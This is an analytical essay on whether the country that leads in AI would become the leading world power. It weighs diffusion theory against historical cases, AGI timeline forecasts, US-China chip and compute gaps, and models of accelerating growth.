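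Sharma and Goswami instead credit electricity for America's rise. They report that by 1912 the United States produced twice as much electricity per head as Germany and five times as much as Britain. But those figures are too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain. By Sharma and Goswami's own account, it had done so in GDP per head by about 1900. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Machine tools had been spreading for decades by then, so they are the better explanation.

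Neither technology explains all of America's rise. Sharma and Goswami report that American GDP grew 5.3-fold between 1870 and 1913, compared with 2.2-fold in Britain. But the American population grew about 2.4-fold over the same years and the British population about 1.45-fold, so output per head rose 2.2-fold in the United States and 1.5-fold in Britain. That is still a large difference, but roughly half of America's total growth came from having more people. Factory jobs attracted some of the immigrants, so technology contributed to that half too. Cheap land and the absence of strong neighbours must also have helped.

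Great-power leadership also came decades after economic leadership. In 1913 Britain still had the largest navy and the most important currency, although the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's. Historians usually date American leadership of the international system to the 1940s, after two world wars had exhausted the other major powers. A country that led in using AI could likewise have the strongest economy for decades without becoming the leading power.

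### Japan's challenge, 1960 to 2000

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Japanese companies had taken much of the world market for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned that Japan would eventually convert its economic strength into military power. In a poll from the late 1980s, more Americans saw Japan than the Soviet Union as a threat to national security. According to leading-sector theory, Americans had good reason to worry.

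Japan reached about 90 per cent of the American level of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) and then stalled. Sharma and Goswami report that its productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1983 to 1991 and by only 0.2 per cent a year during the rest of the 1990s. Ding attributes much of the difference to computers. Japan made a lot of electronic hardware, but American firms, including those in services, used computers more widely.

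Ding again attributes much of the outcome to skills. American universities were free to set up computer science departments, and many did. Japan's more centralised system concentrated on a few centres of excellence and trained too few software engineers. The United States could also draw on immigrants, while Japan brought in little foreign talent.

Japan is Ding's most useful case because it had what leading-sector theory requires, yet the predicted shift never came. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on the book in the journal Asia Policy (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen single out the case as strong support for diffusion.

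But Japan had other problems at the same time. Share and land prices collapsed at the beginning of the 1990s and left banks with bad loans for years, and Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy mattered. He argues that foreign threats can't explain why the United States did better than Japan, because both countries faced them. Sharma and Goswami object that this dismisses the explanation too quickly, since the United States faced a global rivalry with the Soviet Union, whereas the threats to Japan were regional. The objection has some force. American military money paid for much of the early research on computers and helped to build several of the best computer science departments, so the Soviet threat may have produced part of the skill infrastructure.

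David Kang, another contributor to the roundtable, thinks Japan was too small. It had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per head to match the American economy. China has four times the American population and could match it with a quarter of American income per head. Ding replied that economic size and efficiency together make a great power, and pointed to Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head. In the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's, and its GDP per head about 85 per cent. China's GDP is now around 65 per cent of America's, so Ding concludes that China has further to go than Japan had at its peak.

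The Japanese figures are inconsistent, however. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so with 85 per cent of American income per head its GDP would have been about 41 per cent of the American total. The figure of 71 per cent presumably reflects the very strong yen of those years. At purchasing-power parity throughout, Japan's peak score on Beckley's measure was about 35 per cent of the American score (0.41 × 0.85), while China's score for 2025, based on IMF figures, is about 44 per cent. China has probably already come closer to the United States than Japan ever did. Ding is right that population alone doesn't make a country powerful, but the reply doesn't resolve Kang's doubts about using Japan as a precedent for China.

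The Soviet Union is a better parallel in one respect, because it was a military and ideological rival of the United States as well as an economic one. It did very well on the usual measures of innovation, such as research spending and the number of scientists with doctorates, and it launched the first satellite. In the 1950s many Americans worried that it had more of these scientists than they did. But its planned economy was bad at moving new technology from the laboratory into ordinary enterprises. Ding cites a 1969 CIA report that described this weakness.

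### A statistical test of the skills argument

Three industrial revolutions are very few cases, so Ding's book also uses statistics to compare 19 advanced and emerging economies between 1995 and 2020. Ding tests whether skill infrastructure in software engineering increases computerisation, or how widely a country has adopted computers. Countries with a broader base of software engineering education did have higher rates of computerisation, as Ding's theory predicts.

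The argument is that training leads to wide use, wide use to higher productivity, and higher productivity to economic leadership. The regressions test only the first step, which the result supports. Nobody could test the last step in the same way, because leadership shifts are so rare. Wide use could also lead to more training, since a country where every office has computers will want more computer science departments.

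### Is China still bad at spreading technology?

Ding expects the United States to do better than China with AI. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that most assessments of Chinese technology rely too heavily on novel advances. When Ding sorted the indicators of the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion, China ranked about 14th on average for innovation but only about 47th for diffusion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) makes the same argument and defines diffusion capacity as a state's ability to spread and adopt innovations across its productive processes. China now publishes the most AI papers and wins the most AI patents, but it could still benefit less from AI than the United States.

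Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives this argument only partial support. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares several surveys. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found that 56 per cent of people in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America used AI. Microsoft's estimates show a clear American lead in this share, but they also imply that China has 2.6 times as many working-age users as the United States because its population is much larger. Ding's theory is about productivity, and the share of workers using AI is a better guide to that than the number of users. The United States is level or ahead on that measure.

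The evidence from industry is less favourable to Ding. China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and its government wants AI in as many of its factories as possible. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are aiming to put AI to use, not to reach AGI (Chan 2026). *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open-weight models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers do this at low cost. If that is right, China may be using AI widely without having been the first to discover it, as the United States once did with German chemistry.

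Ding's low ranking for China used data from before the current wave of AI and covered technology in general. A country can be slow to adopt office software and quick to automate car plants. But the surveys count people who use AI at all, and hardly anyone measures how much it has changed their work. If diffusion takes four or five decades, a few years of adoption data also can't confirm or refute Ding's forecast of an American advantage. That forecast is still reasonable for offices and software, but there is now good reason to doubt it for manufacturing.

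American policy could also make the forecast less likely to come true. Ding thinks Washington worries too much about inventions leaking to China and too little about training people at home. In the roundtable, Ding calls shutting out Chinese students a self-destructive policy, because those students add to the American supply of AI engineers.

### Can anyone use the theory to make forecasts?

Drezner finds the book persuasive about the past but doubts that it is much use for the future. Electricity is easy to recognise today as a general-purpose technology, but a government in 1880 would have had to pick it out from many other promising inventions. Governments now have to make the same judgement about AI, green energy and biotechnology. If green technology turned out to have the wider uses, a country might need quite different institutions to spread it. Ding replied that researchers can identify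 such technologies early, though imperfectly. One method counts how many different classes of patents use the vocabulary of a given technology. Drezner's objection is probably much weaker for AI now, because lawyers, programmers and biologists are already using the same models.

Identifying the right institutions is harder. Wei and Solingen complain that Ding doesn't say in advance what good skill infrastructure looks like, which makes it tempting to call a country's institutions effective because diffusion happened there. Ding concedes that the form has changed from evening lectures to university degrees, but says the function is still to widen and organise the engineering knowledge that a technology needs. That answer is more useful to historians than to anyone choosing between, say, community colleges and company training schemes in 2026. Ding suggests that decentralised education systems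 may adapt better but leaves the question for further research.

Drezner also thinks the book pays too little attention to politics. New technology creates losers, who may resist it, and if leadership shifts begin decades before anyone can see them, few politicians will have much reason to act in time. Ding agrees that diffusion is harder to promote politically. Support for one industry produces a small group of winners who will lobby for it, whereas the benefits of better engineering education are spread thinly over the whole economy. Ding more or less left it to governments to work out what to do about this.

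The historian Victor Seow asks who decides that a technology has spread successfully, and by what measure. Officials may count a machine as adopted even if nobody uses it, and even a widely adopted system loses its value if nobody maintains it. Surveys of AI use already have this measurement problem.

The two theories may also conflict less than they seem to. Sharma and Goswami point out that a state can try to be first in critical industries while training a broad base of engineers. They add that relying on other countries' inventions works best when trade is open. A country that uses foreign AI very well is in trouble if the supplier cuts it off, so invention may matter more under export controls than it did in the cases Ding studied.

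### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The atomic bomb is a different kind of precedent because only one country had it for four years. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had expected the monopoly to last as long as 20 years.

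Having the atomic bomb did surprisingly little to make other countries obey the United States. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but an airlift of food and coal kept the city going. The communists also won the civil war in China.

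One reason is that the American arsenal was tiny. The United States had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, and few of its aircraft could carry them. An attack on that scale would have done terrible damage but might not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe. A second reason is that the threat was hard to believe. Few people thought Truman would destroy Moscow over the government of Czechoslovakia, and Stalin took care to appear unimpressed. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied several decades of coercive threats and found that nuclear states were no better than others at forcing opponents to give way.

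The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged the Soviet Union from using force against Western Europe, although nobody knows whether Stalin ever intended to. The United States was already the leading power in 1945, with around half of the world's manufacturing output, so the bomb could hardly have raised its rank.

The nuclear case offers limited lessons for AI because a government can do so few things with a nuclear weapon. A bomb can't write software or raise a factory's output, and a government can't use it a little at a time. A state with a monopoly on very capable AI could use it every day for purposes well short of war, so the problem of believable threats would matter much less. The other American problem, short supply, might well return. In 1946 the United States knew how to build the bomb but had hardly any, and the first country to build a powerful AI system might similarly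 lack the chips to run many copies of it.

### A technology that works on its successors

None of these earlier technologies did research, though some helped produce more of themselves. Steam pumps drained the mines that supplied coal for steam engines, and engineers have long used computers to design new chips. But people still had to come up with the ideas, and the number of trained people limited how fast each technology could improve and spread. AI systems that can do AI research would loosen that limit. Wei and Solingen raise a similar worry when they ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers so quickly and its "self-replication" could itself drive diffusion. Ding did not address this question in the reply.

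Two parts of Ding's theory depend on the limit. The first is that broad training matters, because adapting a new technology to each industry takes many engineers. If AI systems could do that work themselves, a country might be able to rent them instead of spending 30 years training engineers. The second is that invention matters less, because rivals have decades to copy a breakthrough before it changes the whole economy. If AI sped up the leader's research, the leader might keep moving ahead during those decades. The country with the best models would then have a much larger advantage than Germany got from its dyes, and leading-sector theory might describe AI better than it described the earlier technologies it was developed to explain.

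This argument has limits, because many of the old delays had little to do with a shortage of clever people. Schneider quotes the historian Elting Morison on ironworkers who were slow to take up steelmaking in the 1850s because it threatened their skills and their standing in the trade. Workers and professions can resist AI for the same reasons, and Schneider worries that very fast change could provoke laws against it. Someone also has to build the power stations and replace the machinery, however good the plans are. Automated research could shorten delays caused by a lack of knowledge but leave the others much as they were, at least until robots can do the building too.

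## Will transformative AI arrive before or after a change of leading power?

Transformative AI will probably arrive before a change of leading power. Several prominent forecasts put AGI within the next ten years, while China is unlikely to overtake the United States in overall power before the 2040s and may never do so. But forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to 2050, and if the latest of them is right, either event is about equally likely to come first.

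Who leads in AI when transformative AI arrives depends more on when China can make advanced AI chips in large numbers without foreign help. If transformative AI comes before then, the United States will probably still have far more compute. If it comes afterwards, China could match American compute while still being the weaker country overall, so the leading power might no longer be the clear leader in AI.

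### How soon forecasters expect AGI

Most forecasters predict when AGI or a narrower milestone will arrive and say little about how fast the economy would change afterwards. If AI took as long to spread as electricity did, transformative AI could come decades after AGI, so the dates forecast for AGI are probably too early for transformative AI.

The investor Nathan Benaich predicted AGI for 2027 in the *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich doesn't define AGI, which will make the prediction hard to score. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. As recently as December 2025, he said it was five to ten years away. He has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments take the subject seriously.

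Researchers who don't run AI companies tend to give later dates. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reviews forecasts and looks for shortages of compute, data or new algorithms that might stop progress. It gives 2030 to 2040 as a plausible window, or possibly earlier, but its research ended in November 2025, before the advances of 2026. The latest date is 2050, which Lee reports as the median forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026.

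LEAP's definition explains some of the difference. It requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A system could meet Hassabis's standard years before it met LEAP's.

Forecasters' recent record is also some reason to discount the late forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. But these predictions looked only a year or two ahead, and someone who underestimates next year's models could still be right that the last few obstacles to AGI will take decades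 to overcome.

### METR's estimate of faster progress

The most important new evidence on timing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

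This led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, to revise its forecasts substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no large, deliberate slowdown in development, although several leading labs have backed a call for one from Anthropic's chief executive.

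Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of this much acceleration by November 2026 below 4 per cent, even in its most aggressive model. So either AI development has become much faster than the group expected, or METR's figure is too high.

The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other labs' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the figure. Employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them 12 times as productive, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Either people exaggerate how much AI helps them, or something other than labour limits the research.

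The tasks behind the estimate also tend to have clear answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress is slower on messier work. In OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company, the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* had implied. This is compatible with the estimate, since AI could be improving very fast at well-defined tasks and more slowly at everything else. Most work in the economy is of the messier kind, so Naam's evidence is a reason to expect a longer wait between AI that does research and AI that transforms the economy.

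### When China could make its own advanced chips

Chinese firms could supply 90 per cent of the country's AI processors and still leave it with far too few, because their share also rises when foreign firms sell less to China. UBS reckons they could reach almost that share in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 per cent to 678,000 AI accelerators, while Huawei shipped 572,000, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings as homegrown computing push gains*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

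Total output is a better measure, and Huawei's is still tiny beside Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that even if Huawei doubled its production to four million AI chips in 2027, a very generous assumption, those chips would provide only 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Manufacturing is the main difficulty. SMIC, the state-backed company that makes Huawei's processors, is stuck with 7-nanometre technology and can't make enough even of those chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Memory is scarce too. CXMT, China's main memory chip maker, has begun producing a type that South Korean firms were shipping in 2022, but only about a fifth of its output is usable.

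Both problems stem from the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, write that China has reportedly begun mass-producing an older type, which uses light of a longer wavelength and needs more steps to print the finest patterns. The extra steps raise costs and the risk of defects, but advanced chips are still possible. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, therefore treats the gap in chips separately from the gap in machines. China may not need to copy ASML's best machine if it is willing to pay more for each chip.

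Forecasts of when China will manage this on a large scale are fairly rough. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls badly, and the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly and extends them to essential equipment and components. These controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

US export controls recently became much stricter on paper. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need a licence if a data centre gives Chinese customers more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Each 10% of this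 rented compute that the rule actually blocks would set China back by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require blocking at least half of it.

That is far from certain. The rule exempts systems that only recommend content, such as those that choose videos for users, and officials will have trouble checking what a rented chip is doing. Middlemen have also evaded earlier controls. But the rule targets a fast-growing source of compute. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress expected China's total compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million in 2027, with rented chips providing 1.8 million of the extra 4.2 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

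### When China might overtake the United States

Economists have kept postponing the date by which they expect China to have the world's largest economy. In 2020 the Centre for Economics and Business Research, a British consultancy, expected this to happen by 2028, measured at market exchange rates. In 2022 Goldman Sachs forecast that it would happen around 2035. The same year Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng of the Lowy Institute predicted that Chinese growth would average only 2 to 3 per cent a year until 2050. They still expected China's economy to become the largest, but never by much.

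At market exchange rates, China's economy was about 75 per cent the size of America's in 2021 and is around 65 per cent now. Falling Chinese prices, American inflation and a weaker yuan explain much of the decline, so it exaggerates China's real weakness. Still, the political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China's power is already peaking, because its workforce is shrinking, its debts are growing and other countries are increasingly hostile to it.

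*China-AI forecasts*, an online essay from 2024, makes a similar case from history. Poor countries can grow quickly by moving people to cities and copying existing technology, but most then get stuck at a middle income. According to the essay, only South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong have gone from poor to rich in the past 70 years without oil wealth. It adds that nearly all rich countries are democracies and all have the rule of law, whereas Xi Jinping has taken China further from both.

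Four successes is a small number, but all four are in East Asia, so the worldwide record may be too pessimistic a guide to China. A reply to the essay also points out that China's eight coastal provinces and municipalities have 480 million people and an average income close to that of a rich country. According to the essay, China was very unlikely to seriously challenge American AI companies without political reform. Slow growth might still keep China from becoming the leading power, but its AI models are only about six months behind American ones, even without such reform.

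The date when China would catch up depends heavily on how much faster it grows. The table starts from the IMF's figures for 2025 and gives that date for GDP at market exchange rates and for Beckley's measure (GDP times GDP per head). The Beckley calculation uses purchasing-power parity and keeps both populations constant.

| China's yearly growth advantage | Draws level in GDP at market rates | Draws level on Beckley's measure |
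|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 2037 | 2036 |
| 2.5 per cent | 2043 | 2042 |
| 1 per cent | 2071 | 2067 |
| None | Never | Never |

China's economy has recently grown roughly 2.5 percentage points a year faster than that of the United States in real terms, and most economists expect that advantage to shrink. Even the early 2040s therefore looks like an optimistic date for China to overtake the United States economically. A change of leading power would probably come later still, since the United States overtook Britain economically decades before it led the international system.

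### Why an early arrival favours the United States

The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that compute explains why China never quite catches up in its *AI 2027* scenario. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. It expected these shares to stay about the same until 2027.

The fivefold American advantage in chips is split among companies, and the argument depends on how much compute a single project has. Google, probably the richest in compute, had about 15 per cent of the world total and used some of it for other things. OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts two-thirds of them, or 10 per cent of the world total, into one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent by then, which is 1.5 to two times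 as much as the Chinese project. The scenario therefore has China three to six months behind through 2028.

The project thought that AI would begin to improve itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028, long before China could replace foreign chips. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if this intelligence explosion did not happen until the 2030s. The argument therefore depends on which happens first, rapid self-improvement or China's replacement of foreign chips. People who expect AGI in 2045 can accept every step of the argument and still conclude that the advantage in compute will be gone by then.

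The estimate of compute shares has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's figures for 2026, of 72 per cent and about 10 per cent, suggest that the project slightly overestimated China's share. The scenario has been most wrong about China pooling its chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are short of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had already cited this fragmentation as one reason Chinese-made chips were not enough for frontier training. The observed lag of about six or seven months is at or just above the top of the predicted range, which makes sense if China has neither pooled its chips nor stopped learning from American models.

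China could still decide to pool them. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, projects how much more compute the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese firms can use. The last column of the table combines those projections with the AI Futures Project's assumptions that one project has two-thirds of Chinese compute and that the leading American company has 20 to 27 per cent of American compute.

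| US policy | Chinese chip production | US compute lead in 2030 | Top US project relative to a pooled Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with legal renting of US compute | Expands successfully | 3 times | 0.9 to 1.2 times |
| Looser | Falls short | 5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Strict | Expands successfully | 5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Strict | Falls short | 17 times | 5 to 7 times |

In the first row, China would have the world's largest AI project, or close to it, even though the United States as a whole would have three times as much compute. So China may not need full chip independence to compete for the AI lead. This calculation somewhat overstates China's position, because it would be hard to make different kinds of chips in different countries work together on one model. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between the two cases.

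A more basic problem is theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the finished model. Early arrival leaves less time to secure the labs. Theft could erase an American lead of six months, though the US would still have an advantage in compute because China would need chips to run a stolen model.

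### China's "fast follow" plan

China may be trying to lead in AI applications rather than build the best model first. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes what some observers call a "fast follow" strategy. It divides the race into compute, models and applications. On this account, China plans to catch up in chip production over about ten years. Until then, it accepts models one or two years behind American ones and uses smuggled chips and copied techniques to keep the gap from growing to four or five. Meanwhile, it tries to win on applications by putting AI into factories, robots, drones and weapons faster than the United States does.

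Alexander says this account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders have decided. But it fits Kyle Chan's testimony that they care more about using AI than about reaching AGI. China is also doing better than the supposed plan requires, since its models are well under a year behind.

Whether the plan is sensible depends on when transformative AI arrives and what it is like. If AI remains a useful tool that improves steadily, wide use may well matter more than having the best model, as it did with the technologies Ding studied. A later arrival would also give Chinese chipmakers their ten years. But if American AI became superintelligent while Chinese AI was still a year behind, more robots might not help China much. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence, since they would otherwise worry more about being second.

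American policy on chip sales could change the compute gap between the United States and China faster than Chinese industry can. Alexander cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, and ten times as much if it continued. The institute calculated that approving exports of the B30A, a powerful Nvidia chip, would reduce the advantage to less than four times. If other American companies also sold comparable chips, China could add slightly more compute than the United States.

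Supporters of chip sales, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that they keep China dependent on American technology, while export controls push it towards self-reliance. They seem partly right, since several Chinese chipmakers reported enormous revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026, and every sale Nvidia loses gives them money for research. Alexander replies that China would develop its own chips anyway, as it has in other industries where foreigners sold it technology. He seems mostly right for now, because Chinese chipmaking is most short of advanced machines and usable memory, and extra revenue can't quickly buy either. Money might matter a lot more over 10 or 15 years.

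### Energy, talent and cheap chips

China's lead in electricity is the most common objection to the claim that compute favours the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy and the rich democracies as dominant in semiconductors. The AI Futures Project answers that AI companies need power only for the chips they have, and that the United States can probably find enough for the next few years. It admits this answer gets weaker the later transformative AI arrives. By the mid-2030s, China might have plenty of both chips and power while American companies are still waiting for grid connections.

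China's talent is a harder objection to dismiss. China has four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project replies that algorithmic ideas leak quickly between companies and countries, and that the United States recruits from the whole world. It also argues that researchers are worth less than they seem, because they need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a research workforce a thousand times larger, with every researcher as good as the best alive, makes progress only 25 times as fast. It concludes that two to four times as much talent would barely matter.

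The project's own numbers don't quite support that conclusion. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a constant power, that power must be about 0.47 for a thousandfold increase in researchers to make progress 25 times as fast. Twice as many researchers would then make progress 1.4 times as fast, and four times as many would make it 1.9 times as fast, which is about the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. The constant power is a simplification, and some of the 25-fold gain comes from better researchers rather than more of them. But if China had four times the talent, it would matter. The better replies are that ideas leak and that the United States attracts researchers from abroad, though the second is weaker now that far fewer AI researchers are moving there.

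Some people also expect China to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This works only up to a point, because China has too little manufacturing capacity and using more chips makes that shortage worse. The AI Futures Project estimates that a Huawei system from 2025 needed about twice as much silicon and twice as much memory as Nvidia's to do the same work. That is expensive, but a government could pay for it if the factories existed.

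Clever methods could reduce the number of chips needed, as DeepSeek seemed to show in early 2025. Reports put its training cost at $6 million, which covers computing time for a final training run. The AI Futures Project prefers a later estimate of $1.6 billion, which is closer to the value of all the hardware the company was using. Neither figure proves that Chinese researchers get much more out of each chip than Americans do, and American labs can copy published methods anyway.

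### A worked example

To illustrate how the two dates compare, suppose that transformative AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving before 2030, a 40 per cent chance in the 2030s and a 30 per cent chance later or never, and that the corresponding chances for the leadership shift are 5, 30 and 65 per cent. These numbers are illustrative but broadly consistent with the forecasts above. Assume for now that neither date affects the other.

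AI comes in an earlier period than the shift in two ways:

- AI before 2030, shift later: 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5 per cent
- AI in the 2030s, shift after that: 0.40 × 0.65 = 26 per cent

The shift comes in an earlier period than AI in two ways:

- Shift before 2030, AI later: 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5 per cent
- Shift in the 2030s, AI after that: 0.30 × 0.30 = 9 per cent

Transformative AI and the change of leading power both happen before 2030 in 1.5 per cent of cases, and both happen in the 2030s in 12 per cent. Splitting these cases evenly between the two possible orders adds 6.75 percentage points to each. In the remaining 19.5 per cent, neither happens before 2040, so the order is undecided. In total, AI comes first in about 61 per cent of cases and the change of leading power in about 19 per cent.

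Changing the AI forecast makes a large difference. The table varies only the timing of AI and keeps the chances of a change of leading power the same. The first row roughly follows Lifland and colleagues, allowing for some delay between AGI and its economic effects. The last row is compatible with LEAP's median of 2050.

| Chance of AI before 2030, in the 2030s, later | AI first | Shift first | Undecided |
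|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 per cent | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 30, 40, 30 per cent | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 10, 20, 70 per cent | 26% | 29% | 46% |

Rounding makes the last row add up to slightly more than 100. Someone who agrees with LEAP has no good reason to expect transformative AI before the change of leading power, and has more reason to follow Chinese growth than the current gap between models.

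### Why the two dates are not independent

The calculation treats AI and the leadership shift as independent, which is clearly wrong. If AI changes the sources of national power, as *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* argues, then any forecast of the shift includes an assumption about AI, even if the forecaster never mentions it. For example, a projection of Chinese GDP for 2045 that assumes ordinary growth in both countries implicitly assumes a world without transformative AI.

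Transformative AI might postpone the shift indefinitely or bring it forward by decades, depending on which country gained more from it. Either effect would follow AI's arrival, so neither could change which came first. The 61 per cent figure is therefore more robust than it looks, but also less informative, because it doesn't distinguish a shift five years later from no shift at all.

Weaker AI can affect which comes first, though, because it is already in use. If China gained more from today's models than the United States did, the change of leading power could come sooner even if the date of transformative AI stayed the same. Expectations can also matter, because a government that fears losing its position might spend more on AI or, in the worst case, attack its rival before the rival overtakes it.

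Some events would move both dates. A long American financial crisis would cut investment in data centres and shrink the American economy, delaying AI and bringing the shift forward. Suppose the chance of a shift before 2030 is 2 per cent if AI arrives before 2030, 5 per cent if it arrives in the 2030s and 8 per cent if it arrives later. Suppose also that the chance of a shift in the 2030s is 20, 30 and 40 per cent in the same three cases. The overall chances for each date are the same as before, but the shift now comes first in about 23 per cent of cases, up from 19. AI still comes first in about 62 per cent.

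A war over Taiwan would be harder to model. It could destroy the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, which would delay AI everywhere, and it could weaken the United States, China, or both.

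## Could the economy that leads in AI outgrow the rest of the world?

The leading economy could outgrow the rest of the world if AI made growth keep accelerating, the leader and its allies held more than half of world output, and they stopped other countries from copying their technology. Most economists doubt that growth will accelerate that much, and preventing copying may be even harder. Under their forecasts, leading in AI would raise a country's share of world output only slightly.

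Tom Davidson set out the case that one country could outgrow the rest of the world in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. A country that did so might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and considers its conclusions tentative.

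### Growth that speeds up

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output every 30 years or so. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's would still be eight times as large a century later.

AGI could change this by letting a country use its output to buy more labour. Today, a country can buy more machines, but it can't quickly get more workers to run them. If AI and robots could do both mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more chips and robots, then spend the extra output they produced on still more. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger.

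The simplest version of Davidson's argument makes the growth rate proportional to output. Output after *t* years is then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Suppose two countries start with 30 and 20 units of output, *k* is 1/600, and they neither trade nor learn from each other. The larger one starts out growing at 5 per cent a year (30/600) and the smaller one at 3.3 per cent (20/600).

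| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| 15 | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 19 | 600 | about 55 | 92% |

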